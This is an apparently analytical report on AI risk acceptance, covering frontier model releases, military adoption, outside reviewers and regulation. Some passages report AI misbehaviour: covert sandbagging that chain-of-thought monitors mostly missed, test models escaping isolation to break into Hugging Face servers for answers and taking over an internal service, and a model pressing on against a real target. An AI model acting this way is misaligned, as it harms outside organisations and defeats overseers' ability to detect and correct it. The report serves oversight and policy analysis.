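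Giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of Astra creates a different residual risk from the public release. The permissive setting raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on a set of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. This capability helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first. Whether to accept the permissive version's risk is a separate decision from accepting the public version's, and it depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks applicants. OpenAI began with a small group of testers.

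The most serious objection concerns the monitors, many of which read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before an answer. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor that read only those notes caught it less than 11% of the time, though it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This affects the release decision because it weakens both a safeguard and some of the tests that showed the safeguards were adequate.

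OpenAI responds that Astra is much less inclined to misbehave. In one experiment, it gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. As with the batteries that never caught fire, the value of that result depends on the number of trials. Even 100 clean tests would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. Astra might also have behaved better than usual if it recognized the test. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", a caveat that whoever approved the release should have read beforehand.

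The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent. Under the military's default for unfinished work on the most critical software, the incomplete tests would have counted toward a high risk. OpenAI had no such rule, and it isn't clear that a few more weeks of testing would have changed the decision.

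The card gives slightly more detail about who decided than the announcement two days earlier. It says an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch. So the advisers took part and leadership made the decision, as the framework requires. The passage names no one and doesn't disclose whether the group attached conditions to its recommendation or whether any member disagreed.

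The card does not confirm whether Altman or a designee made the decision, though one more sentence could have done so. The rest of the record is strong on the opening section's five questions, except that nobody had to represent the people who might be attacked. The delay is good evidence that the decision maker could refuse, at least for a few weeks. The evidence and many of its gaps are public, and the later corrections are dated.

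### The summer's escaped tests

The decisions described so far were about releasing models to users. In July 2026, models did damage before release, while their developers were testing the models' hacking ability.

OpenAI was running a security test on several models, including one it never intended to release. Their task was to break into practice software inside an isolated environment. Instead, they found ways out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models also broke into some of OpenAI's research systems.

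OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the models with internet access, so they reached these systems without breaking out. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise. One model continued after recognizing that its target was real, but a newer model stopped.

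Both companies had deliberately switched off safeguards that customers get. They had good reason to, because a test with the safeguards on wouldn't show what the underlying model can do, and a developer needs to know this to design protections for the release. Anthropic pointed out that such tests are safe only if the environment contains the model. Safety therefore depended almost entirely on the isolation, and the remaining risk of the test was the chance that the isolation would fail.

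Neither company's account identifies anyone who accepted that risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the safeguards were off and what went wrong, but not who decided that the remaining danger was worth imposing on outsiders. The company's release rules may never have prompted anyone to make that decision, because a model that nobody plans to release doesn't reach the meeting where someone would accept the risk of releasing it.

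Under the US military's rule, someone would have had to accept the risk before each test. The comparison is imperfect because the rule covers accidents, not attacks. But staff at both AI companies intended no harm to outsiders, so the break-ins were accidents from their point of view.

| What the military rule asks for | OpenAI's July tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Look for hazards in this configuration | OpenAI had checked the isolation, but the models found unknown flaws in it | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet was reachable |
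| An authorized person accepts the risk | Nobody identified | Nobody identified |
| Those responsible for the people and equipment at risk concur if it is serious or high | Hugging Face had no say | The three organizations had no say |
| Someone accepts a new or greater risk when it appears | Testing resumed two days after responders found a break-in | Nobody noticed the risk for about three months |

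The last row is the most damaging for OpenAI, because its staff had several chances to reassess. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in late May one team saw a model exchanging messages through an internal software service and also saw forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the security test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after the software service had failed, responders found that models had taken control of it. They repaired it and blocked the known routes. Testing resumed on July 7, and the models were back on the internet the next day.

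The on-call staff in effect accepted the risk on June 27, at least temporarily. They may have had good reason to think the activity was contained, and it would be unfair to judge them by what happened two weeks later. The problem was that the decision went to whoever was on duty. A military program that discovered a possible high risk during a test would have to refer it to the top acquisition official, who would have had more authority to stop the work and more reason to ask what other teams had seen.

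The people leading the response on July 5 did not know about the message exchange. As with the Snatch Land Rover, the people who had seen the danger were not the ones who could act on it. A signed decision to restart might have put the two groups in contact, because the signer would have had to describe the known hazards. An obvious way to do that is to ask each team that had watched these models whether it had seen anything strange.

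OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack. If that is right, somebody could have accepted or refused that stated risk months earlier. OpenAI's staff could stop a model, and sometimes did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, it described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to a public website.

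Requiring an official's signature would have helped less in Anthropic's case. An official who signed in April would have read that the test machines had no internet access, so the danger would have seemed small. The military also requires someone to verify that a safeguard is in place before anyone relies on it, and that requirement fits this failure better. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

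The number of tests also matters. Anthropic carried out and reviewed more than 140,000 runs, and six of them led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. That rate counts as "remote" on the military's example scale if the unit is a single run. Anyone accepting the risk of such a program should instead estimate how many break-ins to expect across the whole series, as the Air Force does for losses across a fleet.

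Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a culture of blameless reviews. Such reviews make engineers more likely to report mistakes, because they don't fear punishment. A company can keep this advantage and still name an acceptance authority. Staff would then know before a test whom to ask and who can say no, and the company could still decline to punish anyone when a reasonable decision turns out badly.

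Both companies have since tightened their tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began its review and found suspicious transcripts, and plans closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside partners. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models during tests, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. On June 27, the test kept running while people worked out what the alarm meant. For the most severe alarms, staff must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

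OpenAI has also promised to decide who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it. Approving a restart is closer to accepting risk, because whoever does so already knows that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's technical report gives the date in July when testing resumed but does not name the person who allowed it.

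## When the armed forces field a frontier model

When the military adopts a company's frontier model, several people approve different things, and each may believe someone else has judged whether the model is good enough for the job.

Suppose staff at a combatant command want a model to read reports on buildings in a war zone and propose which are military targets. An officer will check the list before anyone attacks. This case is hypothetical, but the Pentagon is planning for similar work. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) announced a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.) In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White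 House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### Five decisions about one model

| Decision | Who makes it | Risk it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The company's executives | Severe misuse or loss of control, given the company's safeguards | How the model performs in a military task, or without those safeguards |
| Contract and permitted uses | The company and Pentagon contracting officials | Disputes over what the military may do with the model | Whether the model can do it well |
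| Authorization to operate | The authorizing official for the system | Break-ins, leaks and outages | Wrong answers from a secure system |
| Weapons review | Senior Pentagon officials | An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target or escapes control | Models that only advise people |
| Use in an operation | The commander | The dangers of a particular mission | Error rates that nobody has measured |

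The company's release decision may not cover the version the military receives. Anthropic's public service can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military has good reasons to want fewer restrictions, since the public version refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But if an executive accepted the public version's risk because of its safeguards, that decision doesn't extend to a version without them.

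Before each new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. These tests can show that a model is generally competent, but an acceptable error rate depends on the task and where the model is used.

In the targeting example, suppose the model wrongly marks 1% of civilian buildings as military and correctly finds 95% of the military ones. In an area with 1,800 civilian and 200 military buildings, it would list 18 civilian buildings and 190 military ones, so about one in 12 buildings on the list would be civilian. In a city with 19,800 civilian buildings and the same 200 military ones, it would list 198 civilian buildings, more than half the list. The model's error rates are the same in both places, but a commander who judged the city list by the model's record in the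 first area would badly underestimate the share of civilian buildings on it.

No one clearly accepts the risk that a model will give wrong answers in a particular military task. If engineers built the model into a weapon, the military's safety standard would apply, and the weapons program would have to grade the software's contribution to each hazard. When staff open a general-purpose model in a browser, there may be no weapons program and no list of hazards. The commander then accepts the risk by using the model, probably without knowing its error rate.

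### What the authorizing official accepts

A senior official, called the authorizing official, decides whether a system may run on a military network and accepts the remaining cybersecurity risk. Security staff assess whether the system protects its data from theft and tampering and whether it will stay available. The official can then authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or refuse. This is a real acceptance of risk by a named person, but it covers a narrow set of dangers.

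In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration authorized Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified information. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. These approvals concerned the protection of government information, so a model could pass every such check and still mistake a school for a barracks.

Some failures of AI models fall within the authorizing official's remit. An enemy might hide instructions in a document that the model will read, or the model might attack the network. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, so the official has good reason to ask what a model could reach if it ignored its instructions. A simple mistake about a building is a different problem, and a cybersecurity specialist may have no way to judge how often a model will make one.

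The January strategy also calls for rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the Pentagon relies on an authorization that another part has granted. This saves staff from repeatedly checking the same cloud service. But a targeting staff might mistake a model's earlier authorization for drafting emails for approval of their own use. The military's safety standard avoids this mistake by tying each acceptance of risk to a particular configuration, use and environment.

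### When a model becomes part of a weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Some types are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

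Other autonomous weapons need two approvals. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. This process is much closer to a proper risk acceptance than anything else in the chain because the reviewers must consider whether the weapon will work reliably in realistic conditions and leave people enough judgment over the use of force.

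The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review for "urgent military need", though not the legal review. A very senior official then at least makes the decision, whereas the urgent acquisition rules may leave it to a colonel. But the Deputy Secretary would decide without the evidence a full review would have gathered. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this power a significant loophole. A provision described by AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would narrow it by requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

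It is hard to know how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or the Pentagon had waived it for any that did.

The building list would probably not trigger a review because an officer selects the targets. But if that officer has two hours to check 388 buildings, each gets less than 20 seconds, and the model has in effect made most of the choices. The officer also can't reject a mistake that the model's summary has hidden. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that the Pentagon's adoption of commercial models changes who holds decision-making authority in war, because AI increasingly filters the information people act on.

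Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the directive's definitions need an update. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary 90 days to revise the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline fell around September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text.

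Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A law would be harder to set aside than the directive, which is the Pentagon's own policy. But a rule that a human must be responsible won't help much unless the human has the time and information to disagree with the model.

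### Thirty days from release to deployment

In his January strategy, Hegseth directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to make the latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet this schedule is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. The office must also report every month how quickly its main AI projects deploy their systems.

The strategy explicitly accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth signed it, so it is clear whose policy it is. But this is a judgment about AI in general, and it can't serve as acceptance of the risk of using a particular model for a particular task. President Bush's missile defense order, which set no performance standard, had a similar weakness.

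Fielding a better model quickly could save lives. If a new model wrongly marked only 0.5% of civilian buildings, the city list would contain 99 civilian buildings instead of 198, and people could die if the old model stayed in use for another six months of paperwork. But someone has to measure the improvement first, and good measurements take time. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. Over 30 days, that is 100 trials a day, and an expert may have to check each answer. Developers could help by giving the military access to the model before its public release.

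GPT-6 Astra shows how difficult a 30-day evaluation could be. Military testers would have had until October 3 to finish. They would have found deliberate underperformance as hard to catch as OpenAI did, and they would have had less time and known less about how OpenAI built the model.

The strategy treats checks such as authorizations to operate, testing and certification as "blockers". It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and pass other obstacles up for a quick decision. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that those obstacles go to the Deputy Secretary.

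The board can therefore waive the Pentagon's own rules but not acts of Congress. It could probably waive an internal testing rule, or the instruction that only the top acquisition official may accept high risks, but it could not waive the legal requirement for an operational test report on major weapons. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the 2026 defense act also contains binding requirements on AI cybersecurity and assessment teams.

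Directive 3000.09 is a harder case because it isn't a statute, so the board's power might cover it, but the directive reserves its waiver for the Deputy Secretary. The better reading is that the board must send waiver requests to the Deputy Secretary. The Pentagon should put this in writing, because the same under secretary oversees the board and helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

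The strategy doesn't require the board to explain its waivers in writing or to name someone to accept the resulting risk. Officials who use the rapid acquisition authority described earlier must justify each waiver in writing, and the board should do at least as much. If it waives a test of the targeting model, the commander needs to know which test.

### Anthropic's two limits

The strategy also requires "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic wouldn't accept it. Its terms for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During talks that began in fall 2025, the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

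Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based the proposals on its understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

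The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, this is a serious objection, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. Thayer (2026) also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

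On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused a final demand. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from all commercial activity with it. The Pentagon formally made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

The courts have reached different results:

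- **California, August 27.** Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other business with the company.
- **Washington, D.C., September 25.** A federal appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorized tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

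On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, based on the court's record in three earlier cases.

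The California case also exposed a problem with who assessed the risk. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess a supplier before such a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". An official trying to close a deal shouldn't also write the independent assessment of the other party.

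### What the supplier still owes

A supplier's responsibility should follow what it knows and what it can still control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down, and has no technical way to enforce its two limits. The company might never find out if an officer used Claude in a prohibited way.

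Holding Anthropic responsible for a commander's choice of target would be unreasonable under those conditions. The Pentagon controls the task, the data and the checks on the answers, so its officials should accept the risk of using the model. The Pentagon claimed that authority when it demanded "any lawful use". It should name the people who will exercise it, because a use can be lawful without being safe. For example, a commander may have legal authority to attack military targets but rely on a model that is bad at finding them.

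The supplier remains responsible for how it trained the model, what it tested and what it told the customer, and it can refuse to sell. Its responsibilities matter more on a classified network than on a public service. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI noticed within days and withdrew the update. But a supplier that can't observe how the military uses its model has to warn the customer beforehand and rely on the customer to report failures.

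Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare can be read partly as a hazard notice, because the company was telling its customer that this use was beyond the model's abilities. In an ordinary weapons program, engineers would investigate such a warning, and an official who wanted to go ahead anyway would have to accept the risk. The surveillance limit was different because it rested partly on Anthropic's view that the law was out of date, and knowing a model's weaknesses gives a developer no special authority over what the law should be.

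The Pentagon and its suppliers could agree to contracts that require the supplier to list a model's known limits, such as tasks it performs badly and unfinished tests. If the military wanted to exceed one of those limits, a named official would sign for that use without needing the supplier's approval. This would meet the Pentagon's objection to calling a company for permission during an operation, and a commander would know in advance whether someone had accepted the risk.

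Suppliers might protect themselves by warning about everything, and officials would then learn to sign without reading. Requiring evidence for each warning, such as a measured error rate or a specific missing test, would make blanket warnings harder to issue. Suppliers would also need a way to send what they discover later to users on classified networks. For example, a military staff already using Astra to choose targets should have received OpenAI's later caveat about its safety evidence on the day it appeared, along with a named official's decision on whether to keep using the model.

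## Outside reviewers, regulators and courts

So far, the people accepting risk have worked for the organization that wanted the weapon or model in use. Outsiders might inspect the evidence, stop the product or impose a penalty after somebody gets hurt, but few can do all three. The testing organization METR can inspect some of Anthropic's evidence but has no power over its releases. A court can order compensation, usually years later. The European Commission can inspect, restrict and fine. But as of December 6, 2026, it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's escaped tests, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

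### What METR saw

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" in its August 2026 risk report. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The report covered models up to July 15, including Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

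Anthropic supported the rating with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the known faults would do little harm, and that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely. If such a fault did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also had Claude review the assessment.

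Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

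They nevertheless found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These positions are compatible. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that the risk is high. If the methods would rate 95% of safe models "low" but also 70% of dangerous ones, a "low" rating reduces that chance only to about 16%. If the methods would miss only 10% of dangerous models, the chance falls below 3%. A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence unless the method would usually have caught the problem.

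Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders reading the redacted report had no way to know this until METR published its review on October 20.

METR's main reason for agreeing also goes out of date quickly. If a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, the next model needs a new assessment. The review appeared 97 days after the report's July cutoff, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

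Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But METR could not have stopped a release, and most of the models it reviewed were already in use.

### What a reviewer without a veto can change

METR's reviews can still improve the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An executive who had accepted the risk in February because of that survey would have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, and METR reviewed those too.

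In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from models in use on July 15 had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The executives who sign are supposed to use such a threshold to decide when to change their plans.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR much more access for this later work, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger. METR had secured the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings, so readers at least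 know what kind of evidence is missing. Still, the account they got in November was heavily cut, even though it covered a more thorough review than the lightweight one reported in full in October.

Outside reviewers have had more limited access before release. METR (2026) had ten business days to review Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR did this work without pay.

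Anthropic has since promised METR employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Dario Amodei compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to the company socially. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them.

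Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for an unwelcome finding. But METR has published unwelcome findings several times, which is evidence against the claim that its reviews are worthless. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different problem, which greater independence would not solve. Companies rarely make standardized claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger.

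Anthropic could easily improve its process by borrowing from the Navy, where an official must sign if an objection from the explosives board is unresolved. It could promise that if METR disputes a risk rating, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will publish a signed answer before the next major release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the August report.

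### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for governments. Their advantages over METR are that government specialists can use classified knowledge about weapons and can compare models from competing companies without needing any one company's business. But companies have generally given them access by agreement, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

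In 2024, for example, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried publicly known methods of getting around the model's built-in safeguards, and most of them worked. Anthropic released the model on October 22, and the institutes published their findings on November 19. The release may have been reasonable, since the company had other protections and competing models had similar weaknesses, but no official had to approve it after reading the findings.

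OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the British institute had finished testing it. Major weapons have to wait for a report from the Pentagon's test director. A similar rule for AI models would at least give testers time to finish, but a short-staffed institute could then delay a useful model by months.

### What the EU asks of companies

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

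The code comes closer to the military idea of risk acceptance than any other AI rule discussed here. A company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, using measurable levels of capability where possible. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests and other uncertainties. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

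The company still chooses how much risk to accept. Two companies could find the same danger, set different limits and both comply, although the Commission could challenge a limit it thought too lenient.

The code also divides up the work of managing risk:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees it.
- Senior executives own the risks that come from their parts of the business, such as research or products.
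- Another executive supports and monitors the process, and may not also run the business activities that create the risk.
- Someone provides assurance, through internal auditors or outside assessors, that the process works.

The separation between running the business and monitoring its risks is valuable. The Army's 2026 reform reduced that separation by giving the executive who delivers equipment the power to release it. But the code assigns responsibilities to roles and doesn't require one person to sign for a given model. After an accident, the research chief and the product chief could each say that the other owned the risk, and both might be partly right.

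A company normally gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on a new model by the time the model goes on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim report and the office is confident that it is acting in good faith. Neither deadline gives the office time to approve the model before its release.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that refuse to sign the code.

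Two exclusions leave large gaps in the Act. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a version of a model used only for targeting. It also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company might have no duties under the Act during the kind of test in which the models caused the most damage this summer.

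### What California and New York ask

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside involvement in them.

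The company must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody would probably have to qualify on other grounds, for example if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception.

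SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. This gives an overruled adviser a protected way to raise such concerns outside the company, which the companies' own release rules can't provide.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. After Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, it closely resembles California's law, but companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The legislature's original version would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have considered whether the company should have accepted the risk. Under the final version, the main questions are whether the company published its framework, followed it and told the truth.

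| Law | Must someone accountable be named for each release? | Does a regulator approve the release first? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No, but the code requires companies to assign responsibility to senior roles | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
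| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly as more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A single fine, even at the maximum, would be at most 0.1% of that damage. The threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably matters more to a large developer than the fine does.

A law that holds companies to their own promises can also encourage them to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized Anthropic for creating a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin objected that the framework contains nothing binding about internal use of models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, and he has a reasonable point that a company will experiment less with voluntary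 safeguards if each one becomes a legal duty. But the state then enforces the compliance framework, and the protections that matter may appear only in the safety policy that the public reads.

### When a soldier is hurt by accepted equipment

American soldiers can rarely sue their government for injuries connected with their service. The Supreme Court established this rule in 1950 in *Feres v. United States*. Rudolph Feres, an Army lieutenant, had died in a barracks fire in New York, and his family argued that the Army should have known the heating system made the building unsafe. The court held that the law allowing people to sue the government for negligence did not cover injuries "incident to service".

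The facts of *Feres* closely resemble the example of the drone with the fire-prone battery. If the drone burned down a barracks in the United States, soldiers' families would almost certainly lose a negligence case against the Army, even if a colonel had knowingly accepted a risk reserved for a more senior official. Suing the colonel wouldn't help either, because the government normally takes an employee's place as defendant when the employee was acting within the job, and *Feres* then blocks the claim.

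Soldiers and their families can receive medical care, disability payments and death benefits without proving that anyone was negligent. Supporters of the rule also argue that judges should not second-guess military orders. That is a good reason to keep courts out of decisions made under fire, but a weaker one for a decision about battery chargers that an official had months to make. Congress has allowed one significant exception, for malpractice in military hospitals, but the Pentagon decides those claims itself.

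A soldier can sue the manufacturer instead. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 after his helicopter crashed off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by 5–4 that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

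1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

Suppose the Army had approved a detailed battery design after the manufacturer reported that damaged cells could catch fire. If a soldier were injured and sued, the manufacturer would have a strong defense, and the Army's signed record of accepting the risk could help prove it. The soldier might then have nobody to sue. The third condition is still useful because it rewards contractors for disclosing hazards to the people who must accept them.

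The defense is weaker for equipment that the military buys off the shelf. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and happens to get outward-opening hatches, in which case the government has made no real choice about the hatch. The same reasoning could apply to a commercial drone, or to a general-purpose AI model that the Pentagon had no part in designing. As the military buys more commercial technology, its suppliers may face more liability.

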